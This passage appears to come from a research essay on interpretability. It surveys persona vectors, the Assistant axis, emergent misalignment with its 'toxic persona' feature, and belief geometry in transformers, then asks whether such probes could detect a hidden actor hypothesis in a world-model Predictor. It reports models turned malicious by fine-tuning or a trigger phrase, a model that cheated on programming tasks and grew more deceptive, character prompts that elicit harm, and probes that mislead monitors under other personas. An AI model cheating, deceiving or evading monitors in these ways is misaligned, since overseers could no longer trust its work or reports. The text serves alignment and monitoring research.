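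A model's projection onto the axis changes during a conversation. Each of the three models held 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects, with another language model playing the user. The models stayed near the Assistant's usual position in conversations about coding or writing, but drifted away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about the nature of AI. The user's latest message explained 53 to 77 percent of the variation in the next answer's position on the axis.

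Drift away from the Assistant moderately predicts harm. Lu and colleagues gave a model a role in the first turn and a harmful request in the second. The further the first answer was from the Assistant, the more often the second was harmful, with a correlation between 0.39 and 0.52, which accounts for roughly 15 to 27 percent of the variation. The correlation isn't higher because a low projection shows that a model has left its usual character but not which character has replaced it. For example, the angel and demon roles are about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gives more harmful answers.

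The steering results are stronger. Lu and colleagues tested prompts that get a model to do harm by giving it a suitable character. The prompts succeeded between 65 and 89 percent of the time without steering, and significantly less often when the model was steered towards the Assistant. Steering away from the Assistant made the models take on their assigned roles more fully. When Qwen was given the role of an economist and asked where it came from, it normally named the company that had developed it, but when steered away from the Assistant it said it was born in São Paulo.

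Constant steering would disturb ordinary answers too, so Lu and colleagues developed a version that acts only when the projection is too low:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here *h* is the activation, *v* is the axis scaled to length 1, ⟨h, v⟩ is the projection and τ is the floor for that projection. If the floor is 5, the rule leaves a projection of 8 unchanged but raises a projection of 3 to 5 by adding 2*v* to the activation. Applying the rule to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers or 16 of Llama's 80 cut harmful answers to the character prompts by nearly 60 percent without lowering scores on four tests of ability.

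So the axis has a causal role, but it doesn't capture everything about the Assistant. Lu and colleagues think the Assistant is probably not a single linear direction, and they expect some of it to be in the weights without appearing explicitly in the activations.

### Finding a persona without asking for it

All of these studies instructed the model to play a character that the researchers had chosen. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, by Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), started instead from a character that nobody had requested. Earlier work had found that fine-tuning GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, on 6,000 examples of insecure code made it give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. This is called emergent misalignment. Wang and colleagues got the same effect by training models on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and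 other subjects. For example, a model trained on bad car advice would answer "rob a bank" when asked for quick ways to make money.

To find out what had changed inside the model, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a dictionary of 2.1 million. Nobody labels the features in advance, so researchers have to infer what each one means from the texts on which it is active.

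Wang and colleagues ran GPT-4o on 44 test questions before and after the fine-tuning and ranked the features by how much their activity had increased. They took the top 1,000, steered the original GPT-4o with each of them, and kept the ten that most strongly produced misaligned answers. The strongest was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters in the training text, and they named it the "toxic persona" feature. Several others were related to sarcasm.

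Steering again provided the causal test. Adding the toxic persona direction to the original GPT-4o made it misaligned, and subtracting the direction from the misaligned models made them behave better. The direction caused more recommendations of illegal acts but no more factual errors, while a sarcasm feature did cause factual errors.

The change in the feature's activity separated every misaligned model in the comparison from every aligned one. The feature's activity also rose substantially when only 5 percent of the training data was bad, although the models still scored 0 percent on the main misalignment test. They began to fail that test at between 25 and 75 percent bad data, depending on the subject. The feature was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. That model scored 0 percent on the main test as well, but other tests showed that it had become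 more deceptive. So an internal signal can appear before researchers' usual test detects anything.

Wang and colleagues point out that their case was easy because they already knew what the misbehaviour was, had a grader that could recognise it and questions that brought it out, and could compare the model with a copy from just before a short fine-tuning. The ranking didn't need the test questions, since the toxic persona and three sarcasm features were still among the top 100 when they used only the fine-tuning data. But they don't know how they would have picked out the features that mattered without a known behaviour to steer for.

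Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated this kind of analysis on four open models. Steering a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62 percent in aligned models and could bring misaligned models back almost to normal. They searched a million web documents for the sources of these features and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

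### A direction that was there before

If the villain persona comes from stories, its direction should exist before anyone fine-tunes the model on bad advice. Nadaf tested this on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct by having it read identical words from a reckless speaker and a cautious one. In each of four unrelated domains, Nadaf extracted four directions and took the subspace they span. The four subspaces overlapped by 0.51, on a scale where 1 is complete overlap and 0.0008 is chance. The model therefore represents the difference between a reckless and a cautious speaker in much the same way in code as in sports.

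Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on bad advice while removing this subspace from its activations at every step. This reduced the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions from 27.7 percent without the removal to zero. Removing a random subspace of the same size left the rate at 27.5 percent. Adding the subspace at increasing strength to a model not trained on the bad advice raised misalignment from 0 to 45.4 percent, while adding a random vector had no effect.

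This result is less clean than it looks, because the model also stopped giving the bad advice it was being trained on. The removal may have taken away its ability to portray any bad adviser, rather than something specific to broad misalignment. When Nadaf instead removed the subspace after fine-tuning, misalignment fell by only 36 percent. A direction that was necessary for forming a disposition may therefore account for only part of what the model does once the disposition has formed. All of these results come from one model.

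Nadaf used a model that had already been through assistant training, so the experiment doesn't show when the subspace first appeared. Moskvoretskii and colleagues examined 17 saved versions of the open model OLMo-3-7B from its pretraining. They could extract usable persona vectors after 0.22 percent of pretraining, and these early vectors still steered the finished chat model. The cosine similarity to the final vectors was only about 0.3 at first and rose steadily. Still, predicting text seems to be enough to produce directions for at least some characters, long before assistant training.

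### The same direction under another character

A direction found in one persona may mean something else in another. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B many pairs of tasks and recorded which task each model chose. They used these choices to score how strongly each model preferred each task, then trained a linear probe to predict the scores from activations. On new tasks, the correlation between predicted and actual scores was 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen.

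The probe was trained only on the ordinary Assistant and then applied to Gemma in an evil persona. It scored harmful tasks 4.52 points lower than harmless ones for the Assistant, but 1.15 points higher for the evil persona. A probe on a separate network that only encodes the content of the text did not show this reversal, so the words of the conversation probably don't explain it. The direction seems to represent what the model's current character wants, whichever character that is.

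Steering supports this. When the direction from the Assistant was used to push Gemma towards one task and away from the other, the probability that it chose the favoured task went from about 0.05 to 0.95 on average across six personas. On open-ended questions, the same push made the evil persona more evil but didn't measurably change how evil the Assistant was. A monitor that treated a high projection onto this direction as a sign of good values would therefore be badly wrong about the evil persona.

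The transfer was also incomplete. The Assistant's probe predicted the evil persona's preferences with a correlation of only 0.24, though this is still better than the −0.15 from assuming that both have the same preferences. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* reaches a more pessimistic conclusion about traits such as assertiveness. A trait's vector was materially different when extracted again under different personas, and probes differed in how well they worked. Probes from the default Assistant may therefore become less reliable as a model moves away from that persona, which is when a monitor is most useful.

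The two findings are compatible because personas can share a direction closely enough for steering to work, yet differ enough that reading the direction as a fixed scale is misleading.

### What makes the signature clean

The standard recipe relies on several conditions that are easy to overlook when it works.

The model has to show the trait on request. Zeng and colleagues could not extract an "evil" vector from OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b in the standard way, because it refused to write evil answers and left them with nothing to put on one side of the subtraction. Moskvoretskii and colleagues had the same difficulty with the earliest versions of OLMo, which couldn't yet write coherently. A model can also have a trait that ordinary requests don't bring out. Su and colleagues trained models on 500 malicious answers that followed a trigger phrase and 500 harmless answers without it, and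 the models showed the malicious trait strongly only when the trigger was present. (Models trained to hide an aim are a harder case of the same problem.)

A direction for a trait such as goal-directedness is hard to validate by steering if the model always shows that trait. In both of Zeng and colleagues' models, all nine traits related to carrying out tasks, including "goal-oriented" and "autonomous", were already strong without steering, and adding the vectors barely raised them.

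The trait also has to be visible in the text. The recipe averages activations over the words of an answer, so it works better for rudeness, which affects nearly every sentence, than for an intention that affects one number. The resulting vector may also fail to change behaviour as expected. The forgiveness vector, for example, made the model sound more forgiving but act less so. Results vary even among visible traits. In OLMo, the evil vector reached its full effect early in pretraining, while humour had barely emerged by the end.

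A person or a model has to be able to score answers for the persona. This judge determines which answers enter the averages, so if it mistakes forgiving language for forgiveness, the vector will contain the same error. In most of these studies the judge is a language model that is given only the answer. It can recognise a suggestion to keep the wallet's cash, but it could not distinguish an honest mistake in a plausible forecast from an attempt to mislead.

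Finally, averaging over an answer makes sense only if one speaker shows the trait throughout. If a detective describes a murderer, the average mixes a truthful speaker with a violent subject, and it isn't obvious which of them the resulting direction would represent. Sun and Zhang computed one vector from situations in which the model decided how generous to be, and another from situations in which it predicted how generous somebody else would be. The second vector changed the model's forecasts of other players more than the first did, so the two directions are at least partly distinct.

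But they may not be separate. Models fresh from pretraining don't follow instructions to be evil, so Moskvoretskii and colleagues gave OLMo a description of a character called Alex who intends to cause harm, and had it continue the text about what Alex would do. The vectors from these third-person passages still made the finished chat model give more evil answers in its own voice.

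## When belief in a hypothesis takes the form of a direction

A predictor can assign a probability to "a clerk is stealing" without playing a thief, and that probability should rise and fall with the evidence. If the network stores the probability along a direction, a linear probe could read it. Arithmetic gives some reason to expect networks to store it this way, and small trained networks often do.

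### Evidence that adds up

The odds of a hypothesis are its probability divided by the probability that it is false. Suppose there are only two theories of the bank's ledger, an agent theory with a thief and a rival without one. The prior odds of the agent theory are 1 to 1,000. Some records carry a mark, such as an amount just below the limit that requires a second signature. If each marked record is twice as likely under the agent theory as under the rival, and the records are independent given either theory, then each one doubles the odds by Bayes' rule. Ten marked records bring the odds to about 1.02, a probability of about 0.51.

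Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition:

log-odds after the data = prior log-odds + Σ log [P(record | agent) / P(record | rival)]

In base 2, the prior log-odds are about −10 and each marked record adds 1.

| Marked records | Odds | Log-odds (bits) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | −9.97 | 0.001 |
| 5 | 0.032 | −4.97 | 0.031 |
| 10 | 1.02 | 0.03 | 0.51 |
| 15 | 32.8 | 5.03 | 0.97 |
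| 20 | 1,049 | 10.03 | 0.999 |

The log-odds rise in equal steps, while the probability barely moves at first and then climbs steeply.

Unmarked records also change the log-odds. If the agent theory marks 20 percent of records and the rival marks 10 percent, an unmarked record is only 0.8/0.9 times as likely under the agent theory, so it lowers the log-odds by 0.17 bits. If ten of a hundred records are marked, as the rival predicts, the log-odds end at about −15 bits.

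Neural networks are well suited to keeping a running sum. In a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, each layer adds a vector to the activation it receives. If every marked record made the network add the same small vector, the activation's position along that vector would measure the number of marked records. The probe formula p = σ(w · a + b) would then give the right probability, because σ converts log-odds (in natural logarithms) into a probability. The term w · a would be the evidence and b the prior. If a network produces its answer through σ, the log-odds of that answer lie on a line in its last layer by construction. This is less obvious for earlier layers, or for a hypothesis that the network uses without reporting.

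If the agent theory gives every record the same likelihood as its rival, each likelihood ratio is 1 and its logarithm is 0. Odds that start at 1 to 1,000 are therefore still 1 to 1,000 after a million records. A probe for the odds has to learn from examples in which they vary, and no selection of these records would provide any.

### Reading a belief from the activations

Researchers can test whether a network stores its beliefs linearly if they build the hidden process themselves, because then they know what the right belief is at every moment. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, did this with hidden Markov models. Such a model moves at random among hidden states and emits a symbol with each move. An observer sees only the symbols and has to infer the state. If η lists the observer's probabilities for the states,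 and the matrix T(x) gives the probability of emitting symbol *x* while moving from each state to each other state, the belief after seeing *x* is

η′ = η T(x) / (η T(x) **1**)

where **1** is a column of ones, so that the denominator makes the new probabilities sum to 1.

One of their processes, Mess3, has three hidden states and emits the symbols A, B and C. A belief consists of three probabilities that sum to 1, so it can be drawn as a point in a triangle whose corners each stand for certainty about one state. Plotting the beliefs that result from different symbol sequences produces a fractal. The researchers trained a transformer only to predict the next symbol. Then they used linear regression to find the best-fitting map *b* ≈ W*a* + *c* from its final activations *a*, each with 64 numbers, to the correct beliefs *b*. The mapped activations reproduced the fractal.

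A regression on 64 numbers might force almost any data into the desired shape, so the researchers ran several controls. The pattern emerged gradually over training, which rules out the architecture alone as its source. A map fitted on 20 percent of the data also worked on the other 80 percent. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, which kept the target shape but made the pairing meaningless, the regression put all the activations near the middle of the triangle.

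This map recovers probabilities, not log-odds. Five marked records multiply the odds by 32 but move the probability only from 0.001 to 0.031, and a regression that minimises squared error in the probabilities could miss that change with little increase in its total error. A good overall fit is therefore weak evidence of how a network stores very improbable hypotheses.

Agarwal (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, compared a network's predictions, rather than its geometry, with exact posteriors. The tasks have known answers and too many hypotheses to memorise, and in some of them the observations eliminate hypotheses until few remain. Small transformers came within 0.001 to 0.0001 bits of the exact posterior, while simpler networks of the same capacity were worse by orders of magnitude. Its sequel, *Geometric Scaling of Bayesian Inference in LLMs* (2025), reports looser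 figures for the small networks: errors below 0.1 bits on one measure and below 0.05 on another, on tasks with as many as 3.6 million hypotheses. In both papers, some activations are ordered by how uncertain the posterior is. This is also a kind of belief geometry, but a probe along it would measure the network's uncertainty, not which hypothesis it favours.

A transformer processes all the positions of its input in parallel, so it can't apply the Bayesian update rule one symbol at a time. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) reports that the attention heads, which move information between positions, carry out a partial version of the update in parallel. The paper uses this constraint to predict in detail the shapes that appear in the activations. The shapes therefore depend on the architecture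 as well as on the correct posterior.

### Which distinctions a predictor can drop

Another process in the 2024 experiments emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the two differ and 0 if they match. Because the second bit doesn't depend on the first, a network that did not retain the first bit would predict the second just as well, but it could not predict the third. To predict all three as well as possible, a network has to distinguish beliefs that lead to the same prediction for the next symbol.

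Shai and colleagues found that the trained network distinguishes between beliefs even when they give the same next-symbol prediction. The process it was trained on has 36 distinct belief states, many of which share a next-symbol prediction. They used R², the share of variation a fit accounts for, to measure what explains the distances between the network's representations of these states. Distances between the correct beliefs gave an R² of 0.95, and distances between next-symbol predictions only 0.31. This geometry appeared only when they joined the activations of all the layers, so a probe on any single layer would have missed it.

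In general, an optimal predictor must keep two pasts apart if they imply different probabilities for anything it will later have to predict, and it can merge them if they don't. The same holds for theories. Let two theories give the next observation the same probability *f*, and let *w* be the weight of one of them. The prediction is

w · f + (1 − w) · f = f

and *w* drops out. If the theories also agree about everything else the network has to predict, it never needs *w*, and nothing in training would create a direction for it. (The network may still keep some trace of the difference, since training doesn't penalise that either.) What a concealed theory could gain from this depends on which questions the network has to answer.

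Real networks sometimes merge states that they should keep separate. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), a study of whether sequence models learn the process behind their data, examined how models extrapolate when researchers apply them to new tasks. It reports that the models tend to group different states, such as different boards in a game, if the same next moves are legal, even though those boards can lead to different games. This is consistent with the result on random bits, because a distinction may be present in a network's activations without affecting how the network learns a new task. But it means that a difference between two theories may have little influence on a network's behaviour even where an ideal predictor would use it.

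### One belief among many

A world model has to hold beliefs about thousands of things at once, and a direction for one of them is useful only if the others don't interfere too much. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) combined five hidden processes into a single stream of symbols, with nothing in a symbol to indicate that it has five parts. Each process has three states, so a belief about it takes two numbers. Five separate beliefs therefore take 10 dimensions, while a joint belief about every combination of states takes 3⁵ − 1 = 242.

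The networks ended up using about 11 dimensions, with the five beliefs in nearly perpendicular subspaces, even when they had ample room for the joint version. Separate beliefs lose no information as long as the processes are independent given the observed symbols. Replacing some symbols with random ones makes the correct beliefs depend on one another, but the networks still began with about 10 dimensions and added more only later in training, if at all. Transformers therefore seem biased towards separate beliefs, even when this makes them somewhat less accurate.

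Independence would be a poor assumption in the bank example. A thief and a software fault both explain the odd transfers, so finding the fault makes the thief less probable. Two separate numbers can't represent this dependence. A network could leave it out and make errors, or store the two hypotheses jointly, in which case a direction for "thief" may also carry information about the software fault.

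*Beliefs in feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026) is closer to the subject of agents, because its transformers were trained on sequences from two machines that react to each other's outputs. A linear probe recovered the correct belief about each machine's internal state with an R² of at least 0.992. Replacing the part of an activation that encodes the belief about one machine with the corresponding part from a different sequence moved the network's predictions about 98 percent of the way to what the new belief implies. The network therefore uses these beliefs, at least in this case, though the replacement did not work well for every process tested.

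For Ehrlich and colleagues, an "agent" is a machine that takes an input, updates an internal state at random according to fixed rules, and produces an output. It has no goals. They also prove that any joint sequence of two signals can be described as two such machines in a feedback loop, so a successful decomposition doesn't show that two actors produced the data, let alone that either had a plan.

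They also hid one machine's outputs from the network. In the process they used for this test, an exact observer needs 8 dimensions if it sees everything and about 22 if it sees only half of the exchange, because the beliefs about the two machines no longer separate. The trained networks' average also rose, from 16 dimensions to 27, with an increase in all ten comparisons. A network's representation of an actor may therefore be more tangled when some of the actor's actions are unobserved.

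These networks all learned artificial symbols. To get closer to ordinary language, Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, had the language model Gemma-2-2B write 400,000 short documents while steering it, at every token, along one of eight unrelated directions. A hidden variable selected the direction. At each step, the variable kept its value with a probability of 0.95 and otherwise moved to a neighbouring value on a ring of eight. Each token carries very little evidence about the variable, so it takes roughly 7 to 14 tokens to provide as much evidence as one marked record in the bank's ledger.

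Jerpelea then trained a new network of 110 million parameters on these documents and compared its activations with the beliefs of an ideal observer, who knows how the variable moves and how steering changes the text. A probe on the best layer reached an R² of 0.49. Its top-rated value was correct 57.7 percent of the time, compared with 76.2 percent for the ideal observer. A control network trained on text in which the variable jumped to any of the other values still reached an R² of 0.41 on the same documents. So most of the fit requires only the ability to recognise eight kinds of text, and knowing how the variable moves seems to account for the remaining 0.08. Jerpelea did not intervene on the new network's activations, so we don't know whether the network uses this belief.

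Evidence from ordinary language models is even weaker. *Stories in Space* (2026) describes a model's reading of a story as a changing distribution over six emotions, such as fear and disgust, but researchers have no exact posterior to compare this with. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) searched a large pretrained model for groups of features that form triangles or their higher-dimensional equivalents, the shapes that beliefs should form. These shapes can also arise without a mixture of hypotheses, when each feature responds to a different range of one variable. Only one group had support both from its predictions and from interventions.

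### Why the line might be straight

A network doesn't have to store its beliefs linearly. A transformer whose weights were set by hand perfectly predicts the process with two random bits, yet has no linear representation of its beliefs. Shai and colleagues cite this as a reason to treat linearity as a finding about trained networks rather than a consequence of good prediction.

Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, offer two explanations of why training tends to produce it. A language model turns the context *x* into a vector f(x), and it has a vector g(y) for each token *y*. It scores each token by the product f(x) · g(y) and converts the scores into probabilities in such a way that

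ln [p(king | x) / p(queen | x)] = f(x) · (g(king) − g(queen))

If the log-odds of male to female are the same in every context that leaves the person's sex open, and the same for "man" and "woman" as for "king" and "queen", then g(king) − g(queen) and g(man) − g(woman) have the same inner product with f(x) for every such context x. The two differences are therefore indistinguishable in these contexts, and we can treat them as a single vector that gives the direction for "male".

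However, the proof assumes that the log-odds stay at their prior value in all of these contexts, so none of the contexts can contain evidence about the concept. This is a strange assumption for a hypothesis such as "there is a thief", which is interesting because evidence can change its probability. When concepts depend on one another, the same approach yields a low-dimensional subspace, not necessarily a single direction.

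Jiang and colleagues' other explanation relies on gradient descent, which adjusts a network's weights in small steps to reduce its error. If a context settles that the person is male, the probability of "queen" should approach zero, so training keeps pushing the log-odds further apart. They prove that in a simplified version of this task, the differences for all such pairs of tokens end up parallel. In simulations with 3 to 7 concepts, the average cosine similarity was between 0.97 and 0.997. In the language model LLaMA-2-7B, the difference between French and Spanish sentences aligned better with matching pairs of words than with unrelated ones. The alignment was much weaker than in the simulations.

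The theory assumes that every concept is either present or absent, and that the next token reveals which. The second assumption fits a concept like "male", which can be inferred from the word "king", but no word in the ledger reveals that a thief exists. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) connects a model's representations to the posterior over hidden concepts under different conditions, one of which is that the choice between certain next tokens changes that posterior only slightly. Neither theory shows that a particular hypothesis about the world must be represented as a direction in a particular network.

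If a belief does have a direction, steering along it should act like evidence. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, tested this mainly on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They showed the model up to 128 examples of somebody answering yes-or-no questions in character, for instance as a psychopath, and measured how likely the model was to answer the next question in the same character. They propose

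log-odds = b + γ · N^(1−α) + a · m

where *N* is the number of examples and *m* is the strength of the steering. The constant *b* is the prior log-odds, γ and α describe how the evidence accumulates, and *a* measures the effect of steering.

With the invented values b = −10, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, the model needs 100 examples to reach even odds, because the square root of 100 is 10. If steering adds 4, it needs only 36. With values fitted to the data, the formula's predictions for steering strengths left out of the fit had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's probabilities. The exponent shows that these models don't follow Bayes' rule exactly. Evidence from independent records should grow in proportion to *N*, as it does in the ledger, but in the models each further example counts for less.

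Bigelow and colleagues interpret steering as a change in the prior, since it adds the same amount whatever the context. But a fixed piece of extra evidence would also add a constant, so the fit is equally consistent with both interpretations. They derive the steering term from the assumption that the concept is linear, so the good fit supports that assumption without showing why it holds. The formula fits averages over many questions, covers only concepts with two values, and breaks down when the steering is too strong. Steering worked in just one or a few layers, and in some models, such as Phi-4-mini, it had no clear effect. The quantity on the left side of the formula is the model's tendency to answer as a psychopath would, not the probability it would assign to the statement that a psychopath wrote the examples.

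### When one direction is not enough

Some concepts need more than one dimension, and *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) disputes the claim that every feature lies along a line. The best-known example is the days of the week, which form a circle in some language models. A single direction can't place every day next to both the day before it and the day after it.

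A model can also represent its beliefs about a quantity along a curve. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave the small language model Llama-3.2-1B long lists of whole numbers drawn from a bell curve. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next one closely matched that distribution. When the researchers varied the mean from 300 to 700 and kept the spread at 100, the activations formed a smooth curve instead of a straight line.

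Linear probes could still identify the mean, with an accuracy of 0.87 in the first layer and 0.99 in the last. But a probe trained to distinguish a mean of 300 from one of 350 became less accurate the further the mean was from those values. When the researchers steered the activations along a straight line from 300 towards 700 and stopped where the predicted mean was 500, the predicted spread was much too wide. It stayed close to 100 when they followed the curve instead.

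The probability of a yes-or-no hypothesis is a single number, so a line might be enough to represent it. A theory about a thief also has to include when the thefts began, how much is missing and which accounts the thief avoids, and the representation of those details could curve in the same way. A probe trained on large, recent thefts might then do badly on small, old ones. The experiments with bell curves used only numbers, so nobody knows yet how much curvature to expect in beliefs about people.

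There is a further complication even if everything is linear. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) separates two claims that people often run together. One is that an activation is a sum of feature vectors, each multiplied by the strength of its feature. The other is that the next layer can recover each strength with a linear probe. The vector that represents a feature and the vector that reads it can be different. Suppose that "thief" adds multiples of (1, 0) to the activation and "fault" adds multiples of (0.6, 0.8). With "thief" at strength 2 and "fault" at strength 1, the activation is

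2 · (1, 0) + 1 · (0.6, 0.8) = (2.6, 0.8)

The projection of the activation (2.6, 0.8) onto (1, 0) is 2.6, which is too high because part of it comes from "fault". The probe (1, −0.75) gives 2.6 − 0.6 = 2, the correct strength. So the best direction for reading a belief isn't always the right one to add when steering. If only a few features are active at a time, a layer can store exponentially more features than it has neurons, and the next layer can still read each one. A direction for a rare hypothesis could therefore be one of an enormous number.

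### Networks trained to approximate a posterior

TabPFN is a neural network that makes predictions from tables of data. Its developers trained it on a huge number of synthetic tables generated by causal models, so it can approximate the Bayesian prediction for a new table in a single pass. That makes it one of the existing systems most similar to LawZero's Predictor, whose prior also covers causal models.

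In *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass*, Gupta, Sethi and Kumar (2026) searched TabPFN's activations for the rule behind the data. They made tables in which z = αx + βy, with different α and β in each, and trained a probe to read α and β from the activations. When they gave TabPFN each table separately and pooled the activations, the probe did badly even on its own training data. When they merged the tables into one, with an extra column showing which pair of coefficients applied to each row, the probe worked well on new rows. They suspect that the probe on the merged table identifies which original table a row comes from, rather than decoding α or β as quantities. The two results aren't perfectly comparable, because the first probe used activations for a whole table and the second used those for a single row. Still, a probe for "the data came from an agent" could fail in the same way, by learning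 to recognise its particular training datasets.

They had more success with steps in a calculation. When the rule was z = a · b + c, a linear probe could recover the product a · b in the middle layers. The probe could also read the final answer by layer 5, but the network's own output step produced the right answer only from about layer 8. Single neurons are less informative. *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (2026) applied TabPFN to medical records and found that most neurons did not respond strongly or selectively to any one diagnosis code. A direction can combine many neurons, so this result doesn't show that the network lacks directions for diagnoses.

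TabPFN also receives its evidence differently from the Predictor. It gets the whole table as input, so its activations can change with every record. Bengio and colleagues, by contrast, train the Predictor on one fixed dataset, and most of the evidence about a theory would go into the weights before anyone asks a question.

Neither study measured how probable TabPFN considers one causal model compared with another, and the network may never compute this. Consider a coin with an unknown bias, where every bias is equally probable at the start. After *h* heads and *t* tails, the Bayesian probability of heads on the next toss is

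(h + 1) / (h + t + 2)

With 7 heads and 3 tails, this is 8/12, or about 0.67. A network can calculate it from the two counts without ever assigning a probability to any particular bias. Yet the log-odds of a bias of 0.7 against a bias of 0.5 are

h · log₂(0.7/0.5) + t · log₂(0.3/0.5)

which comes to about 1.2 bits. This is a weighted sum of the same two counts. If the network stores the counts linearly, a probe can read the odds between these two theories, even though the network never compared them.

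## Whether persona detection carries over to a world model

A probe that measures the probability a network assigns to there being a thief has not found a persona. The standard method for finding a persona requires a model that shows a trait on request, in words that a judge can score, with one speaker throughout. LawZero's Predictor doesn't meet most of these requirements, although researchers could find substitutes for some of them.

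### Running the recipe on a Predictor

To compute an "evil" vector, researchers tell a language model to be evil. The Predictor's context has to consist of statements that are true or false, and "be evil" is neither, so contextualization would turn it into a record that somebody wrote "be evil". LawZero makes the same point about "ignore all previous instructions". The "be evil" record might make it more probable that the user is writing a crime novel. Subtracting activations without such records from activations with them would give a direction for contexts that contain sinister instructions.

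The recipe then averages activations over the words of the answer, but the Predictor's answer is a number such as 0.03. Researchers could average over the words of the query instead. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) did something similar with a language model. It had the model read 1,652 pieces of human-written advice and projected the activations onto 275 role directions and seven trait directions. It warns that the result describes a model reading advice, not the model's own character. The projections also have no natural zero, since a positive value means only that a piece of advice projects further than average.

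A judge would have little to score, because a number such as "0.03" is neither evil nor kind. The labels would have to come from knowledge of how the records arose. Bengio and colleagues treat people's intentions as unobservable, so labels for real records would often be guesses. Researchers could write synthetic ledgers and put a thief in half of them, but the resulting direction might not work on real ledgers.

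A world model's context also rarely has a single speaker. It may hold forty emails from a finance manager, an auditor's complaint and a reading from a temperature sensor, and an average over the whole context would mix the three.

Steering a world model is probably easier than steering a chatbot. The output is a probability, so researchers can measure the effect of a steering vector without a judge. The Predictor is also stateless, so its answer depends only on the current query. But researchers would have to decide in advance which probabilities should change, because they couldn't check whether the replies sound more evil.

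### A contrast set made of premises

Conditioning could replace the request. Let *x* be a set of records and A the statement "a strategic actor wrote these records". In LawZero's formal language, anyone can negate a statement or join two with "and", so "*x* and A" and "*x* and not A" are both proper contexts. Researchers could put the same questions to the Predictor in both contexts, average the activations and subtract:

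v = mean a(x and A, y) − mean a(x and not A, y)

The Predictor doesn't have to play a role or be willing to write anything unpleasant. It can also answer under premises to which it assigns very low probability, because the correct answer is defined as long as the prior doesn't rule out the premise together with the data.

The word "not" is a problem because *v* might only register negation. Paraphrases such as "a clerk with nothing to gain wrote these records" would help. For their own purposes, Bengio and colleagues suggest comparing pairs of queries that differ only in whether a claim appears as a fact or as something that somebody said. Here, *v* should respond strongly to "a strategic actor wrote these records" and much less to "an auditor said that a strategic actor wrote these records". If it responds equally to both, it probably reflects the vocabulary. They also suggest testing translations,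 and *v* should respond the same way to the premise in French and in English.

A more serious difficulty is that the network may not represent the intended meaning of A. Bengio and colleagues expect a statement to get its meaning from the many observations it helps to explain. For example, fraud by a clerk helps to explain invoices, confessions and missing money. But if A is the hypothesis that a single actor selected the entire training set to match an honest theory, no particular observation depends on it. The training data will have included the idea in fiction and philosophy, so the direction might represent discussions of the idea more than the idea itself.

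### A stated premise and one the network relies on

The contrast set also leaves out the quantity that matters most. Suppose the question is whether money is missing from a reserve account. The Predictor answers 0.80 if the context states A and 0.05 if it states the opposite. When the context states neither, a coherent Predictor combines the two answers:

Q(y | x) = w · 0.80 + (1 − w) · 0.05

where *w* is the probability of A given the records. For a clean set of records with *w* = 0.02, this comes to 0.065. For a suspicious set with *w* = 0.6, it comes to 0.50.

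The answers 0.80 and 0.05 don't depend on *w*, because the premise in those contexts settles whether A is true. A network that gives A a weight of 0.02 could therefore produce the same *v* as one that gives it 0.6. The direction might represent only that the context states A, and contain no information about how much the network relies on A when the context doesn't mention it.

Language models provide some evidence about stated premises. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) studied directions in a model's representations from which a probe can predict whether a sentence is true. The probes generally responded to supporting and contradicting sentences earlier in the text, as they should, but often also to irrelevant context. The researchers then moved the representation of a premise along such a direction to test whether the representation of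 the hypothesis that followed would shift too. They concluded that these directions are among the causes of the model's inference. All the premises were stated in the text, so the experiment doesn't show that the same directions represent a model's unstated assumptions.

Steering could separate the two possibilities, but adding *v* isn't enough. If the network treats *v* as a statement of A, adding it will push the answer towards 0.80 whether or not the network was already using A. A better test uses two sets of records that don't mention A, a suspicious set that supports A more strongly and a clean set that supports it less. While the network processes the suspicious records, researchers replace the projection onto *v* with its value for the clean ones.

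| Change to the activations | If *v* represents only a stated premise | If *v* carries the network's reliance on A |
|---|---|---|
| Add *v* while the network reads the clean records | the answer rises from 0.065 towards 0.80 | the answer rises from 0.065 towards 0.80 |
| Swap the clean projection into the suspicious records | the answer stays at 0.50 | the answer falls from 0.50 to 0.065 |

The swap has no effect in the middle column because neither set of records states the premise, so their projections are already the same. Ehrlich and colleagues used a similar replacement to show that their small transformers relied on beliefs about two interacting machines. Researchers should also repeat the swap with a random direction, and check that it doesn't change the answer to a question about gravity.

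A failed swap would show that *v* is the wrong direction, but the network might still give A some weight. The reliance might lie along another direction, or the network might calculate 0.50 without representing *w* at all.

Researchers can also estimate *w* from the answers alone. If they observe 0.80, 0.05 and 0.50, then

w = (0.50 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.6

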